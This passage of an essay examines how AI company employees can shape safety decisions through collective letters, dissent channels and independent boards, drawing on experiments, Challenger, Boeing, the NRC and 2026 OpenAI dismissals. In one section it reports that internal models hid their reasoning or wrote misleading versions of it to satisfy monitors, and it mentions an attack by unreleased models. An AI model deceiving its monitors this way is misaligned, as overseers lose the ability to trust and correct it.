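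A change in behaviour could mean that people had come to see the act as acceptable. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) separated changes in behaviour from changes in what people saw as acceptable. Participants traded in markets where each trade cancelled donations to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one market, each person could trade only one unit, so someone who held back reduced the total. In another, any trader could serve the whole market, so one person holding back would not reduce the total. At prices where trading brought tiny gains and did comparatively large harm, 16% tried to trade in the first market and 83% in the second.

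Participants considered trading about equally inappropriate in both markets, but they stopped acting on that judgment. The result was the same when Ziegler and colleagues put only people with middling moral preferences in a market together, so the most selfish traders weren't responsible for it. AI staff's disapproval of a practice in an anonymous survey may therefore be very weak evidence of whether they will take part in it.

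Other research is a bit more encouraging. In a working paper, *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2017) reported that people didn't use the replacement excuse when a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but were more inclined to use it when there was no such norm. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) were more cautious, concluding only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse. A norm is not always enough, since Ziegler and colleagues' participants also recognised one and mostly broke it. AI companies also have few norms this clear. Researchers may agree that nobody should release a catastrophic model, but they don't agree about releasing a model that succeeds 12 times in 100 when the limit is 10.

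Competition by itself seems to matter less than being replaceable. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 research teams each design an experiment on whether competition makes people behave less morally, then ran all the experiments with 18,123 participants. On average, competition reduced moral behavior by 0.086 standard deviations, or 0.085 in a second analysis. At that effect size, a randomly chosen person from the competitive condition would behave less morally than one from the control condition about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

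The group effects in the mouse and charity experiments are about 0.25 and 0.37 on a roughly comparable scale, three or four times the average effect of competition that Huber and colleagues found. But their results also give a reason not to rely on such figures. The true effect varied between their 45 designs with a standard deviation of about 0.17, which implies that competition would improve behaviour in around three designs out of ten. The half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly gave no convincing evidence of harm. The mouse, charity and vaccine experiments are only three designs, and 45 teams testing replaceability might also find a smaller and less consistent effect.

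### Google and Project Maven

The replacement argument no longer holds if the likely replacements also refuse, so staff sometimes act together. The best-known attempt in AI began in 2018, over Google's work on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees eventually signed a letter asking Google's chief executive to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for warfare, and about a dozen resigned. In June the company told staff that it wouldn't renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later, it published principles promising not to design AI for weapons.

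The signers were about 5% of the workforce, and they got management to change a decision it wanted to keep. But the concession cost Google little. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, less than 0.01% of Google's annual revenue, although executives hoped it would lead to much larger ones. Google also said it would keep working with the military in other areas, and other contractors took over the Maven work.

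In February 2025, less than seven years after making the pledge, Google removed its list of AI uses it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI division, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Their argument is close to the "better us than them" belief that makes staff at AI companies willing to race. By then Google had also become more willing to confront its own employees. It cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it fired about 50 people after protests over a cloud contract with Israel.

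Staff in 2018 won a decision and a promise, but no power to stop the company from later withdrawing the promise. By 2025 many of them had left, and their replacements had joined a company with a larger military business. If a staff campaign wins only a statement of principles, someone has to be ready to campaign again when the company wants to change it.

### Two letters in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government ended its contract. More than 300 Google employees and about 60 at OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic and asking their own leaders to hold the same limits. The signers directly answered the replacement argument, because they worked for the companies most likely to take over the business.

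OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department almost immediately. Altman said it included protections on both points, so the signers may have got part of what they asked for. But they didn't stop OpenAI from taking work that its rival had lost. Only about 60 of OpenAI's several thousand employees had signed.

The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had far more support among people who build AI, with over 1,100 signatories at publication. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees and Anthropic about 5,300. If every signatory had worked at one of those two companies, they would have been about 11% of the combined staff. The true share is lower because employees of other companies also signed. It may still be above the 5% who signed at Google in 2018, but the total number of signatories isn't enough to determine that.

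Executives have since said similar things. Altman called his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on development the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and Amodei wrote an essay about pacing the frontier. The letter may have made this easier by showing that many of their staff would support it. But the signers asked for something that requires fairly little sacrifice from any one company. If everyone slows down together, nobody loses market share, so an executive can sincerely endorse the idea and keep competing until the others agree. A better measure of the letter's influence would be whether any company slowed down before its rivals did, and whether its records show that staff opinion was a reason.

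The pauses companies made in the summer of 2026 don't show whether staff concerns influenced them, because those concerns came at the same time as serious incidents. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes a source who said the Hugging Face attack had started a broader shift in thinking at the AI companies. Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, told Axios that OpenAI's researchers were very concerned because the problem had turned out to be more widespread than they first thought. The attack could have alarmed the staff, who then persuaded management, or it could have alarmed both at once.

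### Models that staff don't want to release

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy human monitors.

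Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the most advanced models inside the companies and give outsiders only more limited products. Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, or said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

This differs sharply from the OpenAI commenter's 2025 account, in which hardly anyone at the company took extinction seriously. The commentator Andrew Curran dated the change to June, when people he knew at the companies began to see more persistent and capable models in internal tests, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Despite selective hiring, opinion inside a company can apparently shift within months when staff see the evidence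 for themselves.

"Many employees" is hard to turn into a number, though. Even if all two dozen people worked at the two companies, they would be about 0.25% of the combined staff, and some were outsiders. People who talk to a reporter about safety are also likely to be more worried than their colleagues. Mills doesn't describe a launch that staff stopped, or one that executives forced through over their objections.

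Both companies replied that they were prepared to slow down. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic said it might "hold back even when it costs us" and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. It also warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Anthropic has a point, because a company that keeps a model private can still use it for its own research, and the July attack on Hugging Face came from models that hadn't been released. If staff object only to releases, management could agree with them, give up some revenue, and use the model to build the next one faster than competitors can. Outsiders would then know even less about the most dangerous systems. Staff who want to reduce the risk would have to ask for limits on training and internal use as well, and the company would lose more by accepting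 them.

The article did get a response outside the companies. Representative Greg Casar said Americans should hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the following year to act, as IBTimes UK reported. In early trading that day, Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price for the first time. Other news may have moved the price, but the staff who spoke to Mills probably noticed the drop, since many of them could not yet sell most of their shares.

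### When scarce talent gives staff leverage

Wiblin thinks companies respond to pressure partly because they fear losing the people they need. If staff conclude that they work for the bad guys, the company will find it harder to keep them and to hire others. He hoped such pressure would work on Anthropic, which had been privately circulating a draft federal law that he thought would make it very hard for the government to halt dangerous training. After heavy criticism, the company agreed to rewrite the part that limited state laws. When Wiblin wrote, it had offered the states some say over standards for evaluators and kill switches, but not the power to stop training on their own.

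A threat to leave should change a company's decision when losing the people would cost more than giving way. If N people object, q is the share who would really leave, c is what each departure costs and D is the cost of doing what they ask, then staff have enough leverage when

N × q × c ≥ D

Suppose a month's delay costs the company $400 million, and each specialist who leaves costs it $20 million in lost time and recruitment. Losing 20 specialists would then cost as much as the delay. That would take 200 objectors if a tenth of them would leave, or 20 if all of them would. These figures are invented, but they suggest why the Maven campaign could succeed with a dozen resignations, since the company had to give up only a small contract. The delay in this example would cost about 44 times that contract's reported initial value.

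A company can lower q without persuading anyone that a launch is safe, for example by giving staff unvested shares, which managers know few people will walk away from. The value of q also falls if every alternative employer is racing too, since a researcher who leaves gains little. Staff had the greatest leverage in November 2023, when almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, because they had somewhere to go and could expect to keep doing the same work. They used that leverage to bring back a chief executive, but staff can use it for whatever most of them want. If most of them want a faster launch, because of their shares or because they have worked on the model for a year, the scarcity of talent makes the company less cautious.

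The harm each departure does to the company, c, is greatest when only a few people can do a job and the company needs it done soon. A few pretraining specialists just before a major training run may have more influence than several hundred people in other roles. Safety researchers have less of this kind of influence. If they leave, the next model may be more dangerous, but it probably won't be late unless company rules or an outside body requires their approval before launch.

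Staff also lose leverage as their skills become more common or the company finds another way to get the work done. Mills's sources said the internal models were rapidly improving at AI research. If those models could do most of what a departing specialist did, the cost of each departure, c, might fall from $20 million to $2 million, and it would take 2,000 objectors threatening to leave, instead of 200, to exert the same pressure. A large AI company might not employ that many people who could make such a threat.

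Staff who expect to become easier to replace have a reason to use their leverage early. Google made its staff a promise when they were hard to replace and withdrew it when they no longer were. Staff would do better to ask for a safeguard that lasts after they leave, such as a rule that an outside reviewer must approve every launch, than to ask for a one-month delay.

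## Internal channels for dissent

A formal dissent channel is another safeguard that can remain after the staff who asked for it leave. It lets employees challenge a company decision internally and get an answer. It should bring their concerns to someone with authority and require much less personal sacrifice than resigning.

The researcher three months from her vesting cliff would lose $830,000 in shares by resigning. If she files an objection instead, and there is a 5% chance that the company dismisses her for it before the cliff, her expected loss is $41,500. But she will act on the risk she perceives. If she has just seen colleagues lose their jobs and puts the chance at 20%, her expected loss from filing rises to $166,000, even though no rule has changed.

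### From complaint to answer

A channel for dissent should be open to contractors and engineers outside the safety team, because they see problems too. The objection should be in writing, with the evidence and the decision the objector wants changed, because a spoken warning tends to get milder each time a manager passes it up. The person who receives the objection shouldn't be responsible for the launch date.

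The hardest choice is whether to pause a launch while an employee's safety objection is reviewed. Without a pause, the company can launch the model before anyone answers her. But if any employee could stop any launch, managers would soon look for ways around the rule. A short hold, such as a week, is a compromise. If a month's delay cost $400 million, a figure invented for illustration, a week would cost about $93 million. A 1% chance of preventing $10 billion of harm is worth $100 million, so a review with that chance would justify the hold. But the company would suffer only part of that harm, so it has less reason to agree to a hold than this calculation suggests.

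When a researcher objects to a launch, someone must be responsible for giving her an answer, with reasons, by a fixed date. Otherwise a manager can reject her objection by ignoring it. She also needs protection from dismissal and from quieter penalties, such as a poor review or dull assignments. If the answer is no, she needs to be able to appeal to someone independent of the manager who wanted the launch.

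### The Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, the night before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. They wanted to wait until the seals were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any earlier launch. The presidential commission led by William Rogers reconstructed what happened next in its 1986 report.

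NASA managers challenged the recommendation on a conference call, and Thiokol asked for a few minutes to talk privately. The break lasted about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again but didn't persuade the managers. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision. He told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund had backed the engineers, but he now joined three other managers in approving the launch. Nobody asked the engineers to vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

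The engineers could have made a stronger case that night. They knew hot gas had leaked past the seals on a cold flight and a warm one, so managers could argue that temperature didn't explain the damage. The commission later looked at every flight, including those with no damage. Heat had damaged the seals on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 0.3% chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage. Thiokol had those records, but the engineers had only a few hours to prepare. A channel that gave them another day and help with the data might have changed the argument.

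The managers had also reversed the usual burden of proof. Lund told the commission that contractors normally had to show NASA that a flight was safe, whereas that night Thiokol was trying to prove that it wasn't. A good channel for dissent would settle in advance who has the burden of proof. Otherwise the people who want to launch can treat every gap in the evidence as a reason to go ahead.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so a vice-president in Utah signed it. The engineers' objections reached people with authority but stopped one level below the NASA officials who made the final decision, and the engineers had no recognised way to take them higher themselves. After McDonald and Boisjoly told the commission what had happened, Thiokol moved McDonald to a lesser job. It put him in charge of redesigning the joint only after outsiders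 protested.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to regard seal damage as normal because shuttles kept coming back safely. She disputed the idea that the managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. If she is right, an appeal to others in the same organisation might have failed too, since many of them had learned to accept the same damage.

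### Boeing's in-house certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing had roughly 1,500 of these employees and decided their pay and promotions. A House of Representatives committee investigated the company after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Its 2020 report cited a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, in which 39% of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Many of the people whose job was to object were therefore worried about what would happen if they did, although the survey doesn't show that such pressure caused the crashes.

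In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the people whom manufacturers choose to do certification work on its behalf. Those people can speak directly to the FAA, so they can raise objections outside the company. Supervisors at makers of large airliners have a reason not to interfere, because they can face a civil penalty if they do.

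The same law set up an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel reported in 2024 that the company had reorganised the work in a way that reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. An AI company that promised never to dismiss objectors could likewise still give them smaller share grants.

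### The nuclear regulator's process

David Robinson, OpenAI's former safety lead, thinks AI companies should run like nuclear plants or busy airports. In his resignation essay, which Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that in three and a half years he never knowingly met a colleague with experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Those industries have methods already in use that an AI company could copy. One comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants and also has to handle disagreement from its own staff.

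An employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who thinks the agency has taken a wrong technical position can file a "differing professional opinion", a written statement that describes the position, the employee's objections to it and its possible consequences. A manager then appoints a panel of three people who had no part in the dispute, including one from a list the employee supplies. The panel interviews the employee and writes a report, and a senior official gives a written decision. The employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official and ask the agency to publish the file. NRC rules forbid retaliation.

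The agency also has a shorter process for employees whose managers ask them to approve a document they disagree with. They can decline and write down their reasons, which go into the record along with the managers' response. This process would suit the researcher with the test report. Her manager could still find someone else to sign, but anyone who later read the file would see that she had refused and why.

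Michael Peck used the longer process in 2013. He had been the NRC's lead on-site inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, for five years. He argued that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that the plant should shut down until its owner showed it could withstand such shaking. The panel disagreed in May 2014, and the agency rejected his appeal that September. He got a reasoned answer and a second hearing, but this took 14 months, and the plant kept running throughout. The researcher's launch is three weeks away, so an AI company would need a much faster version.

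There is little evidence on how well the process works. NRC staff file only a handful of these opinions a year. Managers may settle most disagreements early, or staff may expect nothing from a formal complaint. In 2016 seven of the agency's electrical engineers filed a public petition, which any citizen can do, asking that plants fix a flaw in their power systems or shut down. They apparently expected more from that than from another internal complaint. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, argued in a 2017 report that surveys of NRC staff showed a reluctance to speak up that the agency would not have tolerated at a power plant.

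The NRC also has an easier task than an AI company, because it doesn't sell electricity and its managers hold no shares in the reactors they regulate. If its staff still fear speaking up, a company with billions of dollars at stake in a launch can't expect the same procedure to work as well.

### What AI companies have published

OpenAI published a *Raising Concerns Policy* in 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit papers. Staff can take concerns to managers, to the legal or human resources teams, or to a hotline that takes anonymous reports, and the policy forbids retaliation. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework directs staff to the same policy if they think the company has broken the framework's rules.

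Anthropic's 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised that staff could anonymously report violations of the policy to the executive in charge of it, and could take complaints about that executive to the board. Google DeepMind and Meta staff are covered by company-wide codes of conduct that provide reporting channels and ban retaliation. xAI's 2025 *Risk Management Framework* said that employees could report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies, but it didn't set out an internal route for dissent.

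In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to give certain safety staff an anonymous internal channel, but outsiders can't check how well these channels work.

Together these documents answer fewer questions than the NRC's procedure does:

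| Step | Nuclear regulator | The AI companies' published documents |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can challenge | A technical position they think is wrong | Mostly broken laws, rules or policies |
| Who reviews it | Three people outside the dispute, one from the objector's list | Mostly managers, legal staff or compliance staff |
| Does work stop? | Not automatically | No promise to hold a launch |
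| Answer | Written decision with reasons | No deadline for settling a technical dispute |
| Appeal | The agency's top staff official | At Anthropic, the board, if the complaint is about the executive who receives reports |

The first row matters most to the researcher. The model succeeded 12 times in 100, above the limit of 10, so she may think her manager is breaking a rule. He thinks the grader was too generous and no rule was broken. A misconduct hotline isn't much use here, because a compliance officer can't tell whether the grader was right. The Challenger engineers had the same kind of disagreement with their managers.

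The companies also don't publish how many concerns staff raise, how long they take to respond, how often a concern changes a decision, or how many objectors still work there a year later. They could release those figures without revealing anything about their models.

OpenAI staff can email a "friction" address about anything that slows them down, and senior leaders read the messages, according to NDTV Profit's *Blocked At Work?* Sometimes Altman or the company's president, Greg Brockman, steps in. Former employees said the inbox had led to a trial of reserved parking for people with long commutes. One former team leader had received dozens of these complaints and found them very disruptive. A safety channel could disrupt teams just as much. The inbox shows that top executives will read complaints from any employee when they want to, but it is meant to remove delays, and a researcher raising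 a safety concern would be asking for a delay.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had often raised concerns, formally and informally, and much of their work involved outside safety organisations.

Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. These notes can reveal that a model plans to cheat or deceive. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which the July letter uses. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni's own letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, 394 OpenAI employees, about 9% of a staff of 4,500, signed the July letter.

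Over the summer, some researchers feared companies would build models that reason for longer without writing their steps down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni shared it in an internal chat channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and later helped write a similar one. He discussed this with a board member and a senior executive, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. He says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text.

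Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack. He had argued internally that METR wouldn't get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt to help with the investigation, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. So the two men had raised their concerns with people near the top of the company without a formal procedure. They had also been in close contact for months with the person OpenAI would later suspect.

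On 1 September the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began a leak inquiry, and its security staff asked the three researchers, among others, to unlock their personal phones. Investigators found self-deleting Signal chats with Greenblatt on some of the phones. About a week later the company dismissed the three in separate meetings held at the same time.

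### What each side says

Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, and never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, not what he had said or when. He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor models. Balesni says he heard that he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. Both say OpenAI also cited the disappearing messages. Korbak called such messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

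Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and says she asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier. It didn't, and she opened a sensitive message by mistake. She says she told the executive within minutes and didn't share the contents with anyone. By her account, OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing the executive's email. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

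All three deny sharing confidential information or leaking to The Information. Korbak and colleagues point out that the leak hurt their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. Greenblatt also denies being a source for reporters.

In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns and that the company had never dismissed anyone for doing so. The spokeswoman said nobody had approved the use of Signal, but this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported that OpenAI later described a "pattern of misconduct"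 without giving details.

OpenAI hasn't published any evidence that the three passed on a secret, and the researchers can't prove that their warnings led to the dismissals. Part of the accusation is also unknown. Korbak and colleagues mention rumours that they had shared a memo written for the board, and say that the company never raised this with them. The undisclosed breach may have been that memo, in which case they had no chance to answer the most serious charge, or it may have been something the public has heard nothing about.

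Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. The researchers had criticised the company in public for months without losing their jobs. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes Korbak as writing, before his dismissal, that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that it allowed him to say so. The company had also put him on the METR investigation after he complained about its scope, which would be a strange choice if it wanted to silence him.

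The timing of the dismissals looks bad for OpenAI but proves little. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, notes that they came two days after OpenAI signed the White House accord, which commits companies to work with an outside evaluator or auditor. But OpenAI's security staff had questioned the three about a week before the dismissals, so the leak inquiry was already under way when the company signed. Koch works with AI whistleblowers, and so tends to hear their side first.

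### The effect on colleagues

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. Mowshowitz noticed that current staff had not commented publicly on the dismissals. They may have stayed silent out of fear, on legal advice, or because they had heard an explanation that convinced them.

Some staff still criticise the company. Within days of the dismissals, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI publicly called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct". But Achiam is well known, and a junior researcher may not feel as safe as he does. If fear cut her chance of acting from 30% to 20%, the chance that her conviction changes the launch decision would fall from 3.4% to 2.2%.

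### The executive who opposed adult mode

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in January 2026, when it dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president whose team wrote the rules on how people may use its products. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February that the company had accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

Before her dismissal, Beiermeister opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. She told colleagues she doubted the company could keep such content away from teenagers and thought its safeguards against child-exploitation material were too weak. OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

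Outsiders don't know what she allegedly did to her colleague, and no public evidence shows that her opposition to adult mode led to her dismissal. An executive can be right about a product and still mistreat someone at work. The company also had a good reason to say little, since publishing the details could harm the person who complained.

### Real secrets and convenient ones

A confidentiality rule that covers almost everything a safety researcher knows gives managers a reason to dismiss her whenever they want one. AI companies do have secrets worth protecting, since a rival could save a great deal of money by learning how a new model works, and a careless conversation could help someone steal it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions that a man had recently been arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms.

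Honest and dishonest companies would give nearly the same public explanation for dismissing an employee who had raised safety concerns: the employee mishandled information, and they can't discuss the details. The employee's denial is also weak evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the dismissal was a pretext. If 90% of wrongly accused employees and 70% of guilty ones deny the charge, a denial raises that chance only to 56%. A finding from an independent reviewer who saw the evidence and judged such cases correctly 80% of the time would move it from 50% to either 80% or 20%.

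It also isn't surprising that the accused were outspoken about safety. An inquiry into a leak to an outside safety researcher naturally starts with the employees who talk to him, who tend to work on safety and care a lot about it. An honest inquiry could therefore lead to the dismissal of three prominent critics.

Some people are suspicious anyway because of past cases. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that the company was really punishing him for taking security concerns to the board. After the 2026 dismissals, Girish Sastry, who used to work at OpenAI, argued that such cases were too frequent to be coincidences.

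Outsiders can't test that argument without knowing how many other people OpenAI dismisses for mishandling information, a number the company doesn't publish. If a tenth of its staff were outspoken about safety and it dismissed 30 people for this in a year, about three of them would be outspoken by chance. If it dismissed only three and all were outspoken, chance would be a poor explanation, unless one inquiry had singled them out because they knew the same person.

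### Rules for talking to evaluators

After their dismissal, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Korbak says policies for the Hugging Face investigation changed while he was working on it. If so, an employee who followed the rules in July could seem to have broken them by September.

Anthropic gives staff a clearer starting point by telling them to share information with METR unless it falls into a listed category, such as model architecture (a model's internal design). Researchers don't need to ask permission for every conversation, and a manager who accuses one of oversharing has to say which category the information fell into. But the architecture exclusion covers the subject of the OpenAI dispute. If a new design makes a model harder to monitor, an Anthropic researcher may be unable to explain the danger properly to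 the METR staff assessing it.

OpenAI's arrangements with outside assessors, announced in November, restrict conversations more tightly. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, one of the assessors, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, as Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

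The confirmation rule is defensible, because employees sometimes repeat gossip or misunderstand a result. The approved list is harder to justify, because managers may leave off the employee who most needs to speak privately, and the company would find out that she had tried to speak. METR has proposed that companies allow private staff interviews, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A company could permit these interviews and still require the evaluator to keep specified secrets, since an evaluator that leaked them would soon lose access everywhere.

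Employees also need someone to ask about borderline cases, such as whether a researcher may show an evaluator a document that mentions a training method. The company could name an officer to answer these questions in writing within one working day, and promise not to discipline anyone who followed the answer. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and kept his managers informed. Written approval to share the proposal would have made at least that part of the dispute much easier to settle.

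The company should also provide a messaging system for these conversations and keep the messages. Disappearing messages protect secrets if someone steals a phone, but they destroy evidence that might clear an innocent employee or expose a guilty one. Staff might be less frank if their managers could read everything later, so an outside custodian could hold the messages and open them only after a formal accusation.

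The most useful rule would require someone outside the company to review the evidence before an employee is dismissed for leaking, if she has worked with evaluators or filed a safety objection in the past year. The reviewer would hear her reply and publish whether the evidence supports the charge, without revealing the secret. The company could cut off her access on the first day so that a real leaker couldn't do more damage, but it would keep paying her during the review, and her shares would keep vesting. A false accusation would then no longer automatically put $830,000 at risk for the researcher three months from her vesting cliff.

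## Safety boards, trusts and board committees

An outside review of dismissals would protect the researcher's job, but the managers who want the launch would still decide whether it happens. A safety board is a board, trust or committee with formal power over safety decisions and some independence from management. It gives the decision to people who don't gain from the launch. Suppose the researcher's objection has a 20% chance of changing her managers' decision but would have a 60% chance of changing a safety board's. The chance that her conviction stops the launch would rise from 3.4% to about 10%, even if she were no more likely to object.

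Members of such a board need to be independent, which means they own no shares and don't owe their seats to the chief executive. They need to hear about a worrying test result before the launch, from someone other than the person who wants to launch. They also need the power to stop the launch. That power is stronger if every launch needs their approval. If launches go ahead unless the board objects, managers can get around it by telling it too late. Finally, members need to be able to keep their seats after using that power, because those who expect to be removed for blocking a launch will probably approve it.

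### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. It later created for-profit subsidiaries that could sell equity to investors and grant it to staff, but the charity's board still controlled the whole organisation, and most directors could not hold a stake in the business. The directors owed their duties to the charity's purpose. Only they and the state attorney general could normally sue to enforce those duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. The board could therefore dismiss the chief executive without investors' approval.

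On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples. Within three days Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, had offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and brought him back. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, also signed it. Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

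Microsoft's offer did the most to weaken the board. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, had reportedly told executives that the company's collapse could be consistent with its mission. That might be true if the work stopped when the company did. But if the staff moved to Microsoft, they would build the same systems there without a charity's board overseeing them. Even a director who cared only about safety could reasonably decide that taking Altman back was better.

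### Why the staff signed

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* emphasises employees' financial motives. Employees were about to sell shares to outside investors in a deal that closed in February 2024. It valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, so shares previously worth $1 million were now worth about $2.8 million. After Altman's dismissal, investors were pulling out of such deals and considering marking their OpenAI shares down to zero, so employees who wanted to sell had an obvious reason to want him back. But moving to Microsoft could have left their OpenAI shares worthless, so threatening to move made financial sense mainly if they expected the board to give way.

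People who cared about safety could also have signed the letter calling for Altman's return in order to save the company. Rosie Campbell, the safety researcher who resigned in late 2024, testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sarkari Forms reported that, at the time of the letter, she had understood Altman's return to be the best way to stop OpenAI from falling apart.

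Loyalty to Altman probably mattered to many, but later testimony shows that not everyone who signed trusted him. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among the first to sign. In a video deposition for the same trial, she said Altman had falsely told her that the company's lawyers had said a new model didn't need a review by the internal group that checks models before release (AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*).

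The board's silence gave staff little reason to take its side. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company. If the directors had published a detailed account on the first day, some of the early signers might have waited.

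More than 90% of the staff signed, but that figure is little help in judging which motive mattered most. If the first 300 signed out of loyalty or for money, everyone else then had to consider working at a company that might lose 300 people, and signing became sensible even for someone who distrusted Altman. The testimony points more directly to fear of collapse and the board's poor explanation than to greed. But few people would say under oath that they signed for the money, so the lack of such testimony is weak evidence against that motive.

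### What the directors didn't know

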